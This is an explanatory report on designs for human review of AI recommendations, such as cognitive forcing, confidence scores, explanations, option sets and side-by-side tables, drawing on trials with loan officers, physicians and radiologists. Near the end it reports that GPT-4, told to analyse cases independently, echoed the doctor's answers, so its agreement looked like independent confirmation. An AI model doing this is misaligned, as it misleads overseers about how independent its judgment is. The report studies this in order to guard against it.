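Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, in one version with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three further designs added a forcing step before the same suggestion and explanation:

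- The participant had to click a button to see them.
- The participant made a decision, then saw them and could revise it.
- The participant waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| Share of correct answers | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
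| Ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Ingredient and replacement, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut the share of people who chose its ingredient from 64% to 48%. It more than tripled the share who chose the right ingredient, but people still did much worse with forcing than with no AI. On the full two-part decision, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that may be due to chance.

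Forcing made no significant difference to scores over all questions. The forcing group scored 57% overall and 27% when the AI was wrong, so it must have scored about 67% when the AI was right. The same calculation gives about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing apparently led people to reject more bad advice but also a little more good advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

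At these rates, forcing would be worthwhile only if the AI were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. This threshold is rough, because small errors in the averages would change it considerably. But it suggests that forcing is poorly suited to a model that is right 95% of the time, unless the bank reserves it for files where mistakes are more common or more expensive.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports forcing in general but doesn't show that answering first works better than a button or a delay.

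*Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the forcing steps, but their ratings were more mixed. On a five-point scale, they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but didn't find the task harder. Average trust and preference ratings were slightly lower for these designs, though not significantly. The stronger evidence of a trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

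Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by *need for cognition*, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the upper half, but only from 3% to 6% in the lower half, which was not a significant increase. They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think, and warn that it could widen the gap between the two groups. But both halves improved about equally at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower, so the difference in benefit depends on the harder measure, fully correct decisions. Only the upper half trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

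### Later trials

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a milder step, a *partial explanation*, which gives only part of the AI's reasoning so that the person has to think through the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In a second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check the answers to both tasks fairly easily once they see the working, so leaving some of it out may only have made checking harder.

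In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six designs on meal planning for diabetes, with 18 people using each. Everyone answered each of 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with added support such as a text explanation, the AI's confidence or questions that prompted reflection. The experiment shows how well first answers held up, but it can't compare this order with another because everyone answered alone first.

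After seeing the AI's suggestion, people were about as likely to abandon a right initial answer as to correct a wrong one. When the AI was wrong, they gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). Their accuracy still rose from 65% to 68%, because the AI was right more often than they were, but the AI alone would have scored about 77%.

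Of the types of added support, text explanations and AI confidence levels came with significant gains in accuracy. Reflection questions and asking people to state their own confidence came with no significant gain, although these two come closest to making a person stop and think. With 18 people per design, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Two other tests of forcing were also disappointing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence risk, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote their own response before seeing one from an AI that sometimes made things up, but this didn't offset the harm from the AI's errors. Participants found the step too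 much work and relied on the AI more when they didn't have to do it. The study suggests they were compensating for the earlier effort, though the same pattern would appear if the step had reduced reliance while it was in place.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study in npj Digital Medicine, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly (summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*).

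Neely reports that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that did this was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

The fall in accuracy does not measure overreliance alone, because physicians would have misjudged some of the sounds without any AI. The gap between 52% and 65% may also be partly due to chance, because few physicians took part. Neely adds that this was a laboratory task on a single skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems would in practice. In the final block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. Still, an independent first answer didn't help in the situation where it should have been most valuable.

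### Why answering first helps some people and not others

The best-supported explanation is that answering first helps only if the reviewer can often get the case right by herself. The meal experiment allows a rough check. When the AI was wrong, showing its advice immediately lowered accuracy on the ingredient from 49% to 8%, and forcing raised it to 27%. On the harder two-part decision, immediate advice lowered accuracy from 18% to 3%, and forcing raised it to 9%. Forcing recovered a little under half of the loss in both cases, but the gain was 19 percentage points on the task people could do fairly well alone and only six on the one they mostly couldn't.

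The diabetes trial fits this too. On questions where the AI was right, 71% of first answers were correct, but only 42% were correct where it was wrong and people needed to reject its answer. The physicians' 52% also suggests that many of them couldn't classify the final heart sounds reliably on their own, although the wrong recommendations may have led some of them to abandon right answers. Their difficulty with the sounds doesn't explain why they did worse than the group that saw the AI first.

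A second possibility is that people defend an answer once they have given it. The radiologists are the clearest case, since they kept about 95% of the answers that the AI disputed. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research that found people struggle to reverse their decisions and regret reversals more, even when the outcome improves. But stubbornness can't easily explain the heart-sound result, because every recommendation was wrong and a physician who kept a right answer would have done well. The participants in the diabetes trial weren't stubborn, but the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and probably felt surer of themselves.

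There is weaker evidence that forcing fails because it is tiring. The radiologists who answered first took no longer, and the participants in the meal experiment didn't rate forcing as more demanding. Effort probably matters more for whether people keep using such a system. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals may accept extra friction in high-stakes work, but that users typically abandon systems that make them think harder about routine decisions. Reviewing loans all day is partly high-stakes and partly routine.

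A skilled reviewer who answers first may therefore ignore good advice, while an unskilled one has little basis for rejecting bad advice. Holding back the AI's answer doesn't teach the unskilled reviewer how to judge the case. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related criticism that forcing designs still explain only the option the AI has chosen. If the AI recommended refusing a loan, an officer inclined to approve it would see the reasons for refusal but get no help testing her own reasons for approval.

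*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI help in an investment task. One AI recommended decisions, and the other built on the reasoning participants had already given. The AI that built on their reasoning fitted better with their own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, while the one that recommended decisions offered more new ideas and took less effort to use. If the loan officer had an AI that built on her reasoning, she might write that the applicant's debts are manageable, and the AI might point out a debt she has left out.

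### Choosing an order

Showing the AI's answer first makes sense when the model is clearly better than the reviewer, its mistakes do little harm or another check catches them, and time is short. In the hotel-review dataset from the first section, people's unaided answers were close to guesses, so asking for them first would mainly have given people a guess to defend. But if the AI's answer is nearly always the best guide, the reviewer adds little accuracy, and the bank should admit that she is there mainly to take responsibility.

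Asking the reviewer to answer first is better when the model's errors are costly and she is about as good as the model or has information it lacks. It is also better when the bank needs to know how good she is. A bank can check these conditions beforehand by giving its officers some old loans without the model's answers. If they score well on the loans the model got wrong, it is worth asking for their answers first.

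The bank also needs a way to stop officers from ignoring the model. The tie-break procedure that Berger and colleagues studied is one way to do this, because a second person settles the disagreement and nobody has to reverse her own decision. The officer and the model disagree on 290 of the thousand loans, so the bank would need a second person for 29% of the files. That is expensive, but the bank could limit the procedure to large loans.

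Advice on request suits experienced reviewers who handle most cases well and know when they need help. It may also irritate them less, since Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their view. The drawback is that reviewers won't ask for advice when they are confidently wrong. If the officer misreads a payslip without noticing, she has no reason to request the model's answer. The software could address this by showing the answer whenever it conflicts with the decision she is about to submit.

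A fixed delay before the AI's answer appears is the weakest option. It is reasonable when the file takes longer to read than the delay lasts, because the reviewer loses no time and starts reading without seeing the answer. On short files, she finishes reading and then has to wait. Unlike asking for her own answer first, a delay also leaves no evidence that she thought about the case.

A bank doesn't have to use one order for every file. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* recommends it for cases where the AI isn't highly confident. For the lender, the obvious candidates are the 360 applications that routing selects, which contain most of the model's errors. But a rule based on the AI's confidence would miss its confident mistakes, just as routing does, so the 36 randomly chosen files are also a good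 place to require a first answer. Reviewers would make one extra entry per file, and the bank would get about 720 independent judgments a month on ordinary applications.

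## Confidence scores, explanations and evidence shown with a recommendation

A bank that shows a loan officer a model's recommendation has to decide what to show with it. If the software shows only "refuse", she has only her own reading of the file to judge that answer against. The software could add a confidence score, an explanation of the model's reasoning, or links to the documents behind the answer. It could also replace the single answer with a short list of plausible ones. Each addition takes time to read, so it is worth including only if it helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones.

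### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the loans where its score is 80%. The table compares two models on the thousand old loans from the first section. Both get 850 right, and both have an average confidence score of 85%.

| Stated confidence | Loans | Right, well-calibrated model | Right, poorly calibrated model |
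|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 125 | 75 (60%) | 85 (68%) |
| 80% | 375 | 300 (80%) | 315 (84%) |
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 450 (90%) |

An officer who trusts the second model's 95% expects 25 errors in that band, but there are 50. The averages don't show this, so the bank has to compare confidence with accuracy in each band, and preferably for different groups of customers too. Even the first model could be right on 390 of 400 employees in its top band but only 85 of 100 self-employed people, and its confidence would still match its accuracy across the whole band.

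A well-calibrated score lets the officer weigh the model's confidence against her own. Suppose she is right on 80% of the loans in every band, and her errors are independent of the model's. She keeps her own answer when the score is 60% and accepts the model's when it is 95%. At 80%, either choice gives the same expected accuracy. She then gets 875 loans right, compared with the model's 850, even though she has noticed nothing new about any customer. With the poorly calibrated model, the same rule gives her between 850 and 865, depending on which answers she uses in the middle band.

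The whole gain of 25 loans comes from the 60% band, where she is better than the model. As with deferral, the gain disappears if those loans are as hard for her as they are for the model.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a loan officer decide which recommendations to check. For example, a model that is right about 85% of loans could report 85% confidence for every one. The score also depends on the data the model has. If the model counts a paid-off car loan as an open debt, it may report 95% confidence in a refusal based on that error.

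Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool*, reviewed 24 recent studies and concluded that showing the AI's confidence helps people decide how far to trust it. One of the two studies they cite for this is the small diabetes trial from the previous section. They also report that people who are sure of themselves tend to reject correct advice, while unsure people tend to accept wrong advice. In experiments that brought people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy, the combined performance of person and AI improved, although the AI stayed the same. An officer who thinks she is right 95% of the time but is right only 80% of the time will misjudge when to follow the AI, even if its confidence scores are perfectly accurate.

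### A traffic light for doctors

A short course on AI doesn't fully protect people from convincing errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They assessed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and that group's diagnostic scores were significantly lower.

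*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a confidence display improves physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric. The group with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

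This benefit very likely depends on the light being accurate, since a green light next to a planted error would have given physicians a second reason to accept the error. Errors were also easier to flag in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers had inserted them, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, the errors come from ChatGPT, and other language models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes and rate them highly.

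Errors were also unusually common in this trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. Only 5% of the lender's recommendations were wrong, so just 30% of the alerts from its sensitive alarm were justified. If half had been wrong, 89% of the alerts would have been justified. An equally accurate traffic light could therefore raise mostly false alarms in a hospital where ChatGPT is seldom wrong.

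Another difficulty is that the rating itself comes from three more AI models. If they can reliably spot ChatGPT's errors, a hospital might do better to have them correct its answer before any doctor sees it. The trial compared physicians who had the display with physicians who didn't, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the doctors or the extra models. The same group saw both the traffic light and the benchmark figure, so the trial can't separate their effects either.

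### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

Most explanations of a model's reasoning take one of three forms. *Feature attribution* lists the inputs that most influenced the answer, such as existing debts and income. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change that would have reversed the answer, such as €3,000 less debt. An *example-based* explanation shows similar past cases.

An explanation can reveal that the model has relied on something clearly irrelevant. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions a lung cancer model whose explanation highlights a blemish on the scan outside the lung. The words "existing debts" in an explanation may also remind the loan officer to look up the car loan.

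Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme, then ends by calling the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights are accurate and seem to support the answer, so a reader has to finish the review to discover that the answer is wrong. A model can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A reviewer who notices the bad reason may reject the answer, and even if she doesn't reject it, she has to work out the case herself.

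Explanations can also increase people's trust whether or not that trust is warranted. Fok and Weld cite research in which simply providing an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Samu and colleagues describe an experiment on loan decisions in which the AI gave explanations in conversation. People became more confident and trusting, but they also overrelied on the AI more and understood less about which features mattered.

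*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and the explanations took one of the three forms above. People who received AI answers with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received AI answers without explanations (0.01 to 0.16).

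If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person shown explanations outscores a randomly chosen person not shown them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even this average may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attribution did slightly better (0.11) than examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02), but these differences may be due to chance.

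Removing five outlying results left the average at 0.10 and eliminated most of the variation between experiments, so the small average doesn't seem to be mainly the result of large benefits in some experiments offsetting large harms in others. But Haag's comparison is slightly biased against explanations, because some of the groups without them saw a confidence score. He also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the result covers immediate help but not what people might learn for later cases.

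People could also make this small gain without getting better at spotting errors. In many experiments the AI is more accurate than the participants, so anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their scores. In the terms of the first section, the explanation may have shifted the criterion *c* without changing *d′*.

### Answers a reviewer can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation produces synergy only to the extent that the reviewer can use it to check the answer. Their main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through, and the person must decide whether to believe it. Without further help, she can either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can follow it in a few seconds, and she only has to do the hard work when the route runs into a wall. (A bad route doesn't prove that there is no way through, so this check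 works in only one direction.)

With answers like these, an AI can help even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine one that is right only 10% of the time, helping a person who can recognise every right answer. She accepts those and solves the rest alone. If she gets 80% of problems right without help, she gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right with the AI.

The paper lists 29 experimental comparisons to support the argument. In 24, the explanation didn't let people check the AI's answer. Twenty-one of these found no synergy. The other three found synergy, but people in them did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five comparisons, the explanation let people check the answer, and all five found synergy.

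That split is almost too neat, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were public. Still, the theory would explain Haag's small average effect, since a list of important features rarely shows whether an answer is right. It would also mean that his meta-analysis includes few explanations that should work.

An explanation can be useful without describing how the model actually reached its answer. A bank that wants to repair its model needs to know what the model used, but an officer reviewing a single file is better off with a pointer to the document that settles the case, even if the model reached its answer another way.

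Loans are a difficult case for this theory because nobody can check today whether a customer will repay, but the officer can check the facts behind the prediction. If the software shows "existing debts: €9,400" with a link that opens the payment history at the right line, she sees at once that the customer has paid off the car loan. Without the link, she has to search the file. The lawyers in the first section who filed invented citations would have found the problem if they had looked up each cited case.

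Fok and Weld consider this kind of evidence a rare success for highlighted text. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader needs nothing else to check the answer. The form of the evidence may also matter. In their list, a fixed written rationale for questions about long documents didn't lead to synergy. Interactive explanations did in two similar experiments, but these differed in other ways too.

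With images, the evidence has to point to the right place. Samu and colleagues cite a study of medical image alignment in which coloured overlays on the relevant areas improved people's decisions without adding to their workload. They also cite a study of disaster damage in which causal explanations reduced overreliance only when the AI had located the damage well.

Source evidence can mislead by omission. The software links only to the documents the model used, so it won't show a letter the model couldn't read or a line it missed. An officer who opens five links and finds five accurate figures may think she has checked the whole file, when she has checked only what the model used. The bank could reduce this risk by listing the documents the model did not use. A genuine quotation can also be out of date or fail to support the recommendation.

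### When a check is worth the time

Whether the officer should check a recommendation at all depends on four quantities. Let *e* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose the bank's staff spend 200 minutes on complaints and rework after each wrong refusal, and a check takes four minutes and catches 60% of errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.60 × 200 = 6 minutes, which is more than it takes. The saving falls to 1.2 minutes if only 1% are wrong, so checking would then use more time than it saves. Checking saves time overall when the error rate is above about 3.3%.

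At a 1% error rate, a check that caught every error would save an average of only two minutes per recommendation. A better explanation therefore can't make a four-minute check worthwhile, but a link that shortens the check to one minute can save time overall.

A poorly calibrated score distorts this calculation. If the confidence score is 97% but the model is right only 94% of the time, the officer will estimate that a check saves 3.6 minutes, when it actually saves 7.2, and skip it.

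The formula also assumes that checks never do harm. At a 5% error rate, the officer gains a net two minutes per file. If she wrongly overturns 1% of the right recommendations, and also loses 200 minutes on each of those, she loses 1.9 minutes per file, almost the entire gain. Evidence that settles a question helps here too, because it makes her less likely to overturn a right recommendation on a hunch.

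People seem to do a rough version of this calculation themselves. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as partly a choice about effort. When they made a task harder to do without an explanation, people used the explanations and overrelied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. When they made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. Paying a bonus for right answers also reduced overreliance. Participants gave up some of their payment to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

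This helps explain why so many experiments found no benefit. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as judging the case, people have little reason to read it. This also fits the finding in the previous section that full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones.

The officer may weigh the decision to check a recommendation differently from the bank, because she spends the four minutes while the bank bears most of the 200-minute loss. If her manager counts how many files she closes, accepting recommendations unchecked may be the sensible choice for her even when it costs the bank money.

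The usual definition of overreliance ignores how long a check takes and how rarely the AI is wrong. An officer who rightly skips a four-minute check at a 1% error rate will occasionally accept a wrong recommendation, and each time she will be counted as overrelying. Fok and Weld object to such definitions using the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under such definitions following the AI was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They propose *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate if the reviewer follows the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. This is fairer to the reviewer but harder to measure, because a bank has to estimate what an officer should have expected instead of just counting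 defaults.

### Three formats for radiologists

Language models can write out their reasoning for each case in ordinary sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. The researchers recruited 101 radiologists in the United States and gave each one 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words. One group had no AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

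| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points | 63–80% (for the first) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

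Only the 12.2-point gain is clearly more than chance (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. This result is much more encouraging than Haag's average.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the five-item list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. They followed right diagnoses more often with the reasoning, in 91–94% of cases rather than 81–90%, so it seems to have reduced underreliance more than overreliance. They also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94%) as when it was sound (91%). They may have already known that those diagnoses were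 right, but this result doesn't suggest that they were checking each step.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so that group received better advice. This format still ranked ahead of the other two after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. However, when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the experiment is too small to show exactly how much of the gain came from the format.

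On these 20 cases, even the best format produced augmentation without synergy. Radiologists who used it were more accurate than radiologists working unaided, but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

### Option sets

A single recommendation shows only one answer, even when two are almost equally good. An *option set* shows the reviewer all the answers that the AI rates as plausible and leaves the choice to her. If she has to choose from the set, her accuracy is the chance that the set contains the right answer multiplied by the chance that she picks it when it is there.

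Suppose the bank's model recommends one of five credit limits, and past cases show which limit was right. A larger set of limits is more likely to include the right one, but it also gives the officer more wrong ones to choose from. The figures in the table are invented to show this trade-off.

| Options shown | Set contains the right limit | Officer picks it if it is there | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
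| 1 (the AI decides) | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 95% | 92% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% | 84.3% |
| 5 (the officer decides) | 100% | 80% | 80% |

In this example, the officer does better choosing between two options than either she or the AI does alone, and she never has to judge whether the AI is trustworthy. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a game about a forest fire. Players tried to save as much forest as possible on a map of 100 squares. At each step, they chose one burning square to put out while the fire spread at random.

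An AI scored every burning square, and the software rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The player could choose only squares whose score was within a set margin of the best. With a margin of 0.1, squares scoring 1.00, 0.94 and 0.91 would stay available and one scoring 0.60 would appear faded. A margin of 0 left the player almost no choice, and a margin of 1 allowed any burning square. The software also gave every square except the best a small random boost, so that performance would change smoothly with the margin.

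The researchers found the best margin by having 1,600 people play ten games each with different margins. They also designed a search method that tests a few margins, discards the ranges that do badly and searches the rest more closely. At the best margin, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people who played without help and 2.3% better than the AI, even though the AI was far better than people on their own.

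This is synergy, but it is small and comes from a toy game. The researchers tried dozens of margins and reported the best one, which tends to make a result look better than it would if the study were repeated. The advantage over the AI was still statistically significant when they combined several neighbouring margins.

The radiologists' five-item list was also an option set, and it worked badly. It contained the right diagnosis in only 80% of cases, so even a radiologist who always chose the right diagnosis when it was listed would have done no better than GPT-4's single answer with step-by-step reasoning. The list was also ranked by likelihood, which gave radiologists a first answer to anchor on, whereas the fire game only faded out the bad choices. Drawing on older research into how people judge lists of possible causes, Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of five looks complete,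 so people stop thinking about what might be missing.

An option set adds little to a yes/no loan decision, because a set with one answer is an ordinary recommendation and a set with both leaves the decision to the officer. Option sets are more useful for credit limits, repayment periods or diagnoses.

A strict option set also conflicts with Article 14, which requires that the officer be free to override the AI. If the right credit limit is missing from the set, she can't choose it, even if she knows what it is. A "none of these" button would restore her freedom, but it would also let her make the bad choices the set was meant to prevent. The button might also do little to stop her from following wrong recommendations. The radiologists were free to write any diagnosis, but when the first one on the list was wrong, they still followed it most of the time.

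## Showing judgments and options side by side

An option set shows the officer which answers the AI rates as plausible, but not how they differ. If the model offers credit limits of €4,000 and €6,000, she still has to work out what would justify the higher one. *Side-by-side review* puts two judgments, options or versions next to each other and marks where they differ, so she doesn't have to remember one while reading the other.

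The designer has to decide which parts to group, which differences to mark and what to leave off the screen. Those choices depend on what the reviewer is comparing.

| Comparison | What the display lines up | What it marks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's judgment and the AI's | The two answers, or the reasons for them | Disagreements | Errors that both make |
| One AI answer and another | Claims on the same point | Claims that match or have no match | Tone, coherence and any better answer the AI didn't produce |
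| Evidence for and evidence against | Facts that bear on one possible answer | Which way each fact points | Facts the AI didn't find and, usually, a recommendation |
| Old version and new | Passages that stayed the same | Additions and deletions | The reason for each change, and changes that nobody made |

### The reviewer's judgment and the AI's

The simplest display shows the officer's "approve" next to the model's "refuse". She can see that they disagree, but not why. Showing their reasons side by side helps more. If she has entered debts of €3,400 and the model has used €9,400, she knows to look for a €6,000 loan that only one of the figures includes.

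*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) tested a display of this kind with 153 people, who each judged four applications to a US graduate programme. One group set a slider for every attribute, such as grades, to show how much it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. They then saw the AI's sliders next to their own and could use a chat window to argue about any differences. A second group made a prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation and the weights behind it. A third group worked without AI.

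The slider group made the right decision 60% of the time and the second group 52%. When the AI was wrong, 47% of the slider group's final decisions were also wrong, compared with 65% in the second group. The two groups rejected correct recommendations at about the same rate. However, the slider group didn't do significantly better than people with no AI, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the sliders from that of the chat. The researchers chose hard cases on which the AI was right only about half the time, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it.

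The AI in this experiment could change its mind too. Let *A* and *P* be the weights that the AI and the person give an attribute, *U* the AI's uncertainty and *S* the strength of the person's argument as a language model grades it, both from 0 to 1. After the discussion, the AI's weight becomes

[(1 − *U*)*A* + *SP*] / (1 − *U* + *S*).

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to his chance of admission, and the person reviewing the prediction thinks they subtract 5. If *U* = 0.4 and *S* = 0.9, the AI's figure falls to 2.2 points. A reviewer who is wrong but argues well can therefore move the AI's displayed figure most of the way to their own. The interface partly guarded against this by keeping the AI's first overall prediction visible next to the updated one.

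In a hospital, the AI may have no judgment to show beside the doctor's. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared cardiologists' readings of heart scans with an AI's for 854 patients with suspected coronary artery disease. The two agreed on 60% of patients and disagreed on 13%. The AI rejected another 26% of the scans as too poor to read, although the cardiologists found only about 1% inconclusive.

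Even the 60% figure isn't very informative, because most patients showed no sign of disease. Among patients for whom the cardiologist and the AI both gave a clear answer, at least one of them flagged 151, but both flagged only 38 of those. The study didn't establish who was right. In a separate survey, 61 cardiologists mostly said they would respond to a disagreement by ordering more tests, looking at the data again or asking a colleague. For them, the display would prompt further investigation, so it should show the basis for each answer.

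### A table of agreements and disagreements

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed GPT-4 to analyse a medical case independently of the doctor and then combine the two analyses in a table. Each row lists a possible diagnosis and shows whether the doctor, the AI or both proposed it, with a short critique listing findings for and against. The doctor can then question the AI in a chat.

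Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them. Other doctors scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where each came from.

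| Who answered | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-opinion group, before the AI | 146 | 75% |
| Second-opinion group, after the AI | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first group | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. The higher figure may come from the median, which it gives as 89.5%. Neither group of doctors did better than the AI, so the trial found augmentation but not synergy.

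Both groups scored significantly higher than the 75% baseline, the AI-second group by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and the AI-first group by 9.9 points (4.7 to 15). The 3-point difference between the groups may be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher than the AI-second group, by 8.9 points, on final diagnoses and next steps, which the paper calls clinically actionable.

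Consulting the AI second also made some answers worse. The actionable score rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 fell by one point out of four, and the other by two. A hospital would want to know which patients these were, because a lost point could mean a less suitable test or a wrong diagnosis.

### An AI that copies the reviewer

The AI's analysis was less independent than it appeared in the table. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group. The analysis contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sample when the AI had received the doctor's answers along with the case, and in 3% when it had received only the case. The recommended next steps also overlapped completely more often when the AI had the doctor's answers (52% against 24%).

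The instructions told GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. But the doctor's message already included her answers, so the model had them when it wrote its own. The researchers chose this check only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample came from two of the six cases, but a gap between 48% and 3% is hard to attribute to chance.

When the AI copies the doctor, a row marked "both" looks like independent confirmation but isn't. In the thousand-loan example, the officer and the model disagree on 290 loans and are both wrong on 30. If the model adopted the officer's answer on a random half of the 290, both would be wrong on 115 loans, and the best possible joint score would fall from 970 to 885.

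Telling the model to ignore the reviewer's answer evidently isn't enough. A safer design gives the model only the case, stores its analysis, and then sends that analysis and the reviewer's to a second step that builds the table. The reviewer can still answer first, as long as the software withholds her answer until the model's analysis is stored.

### How much credit the table deserves

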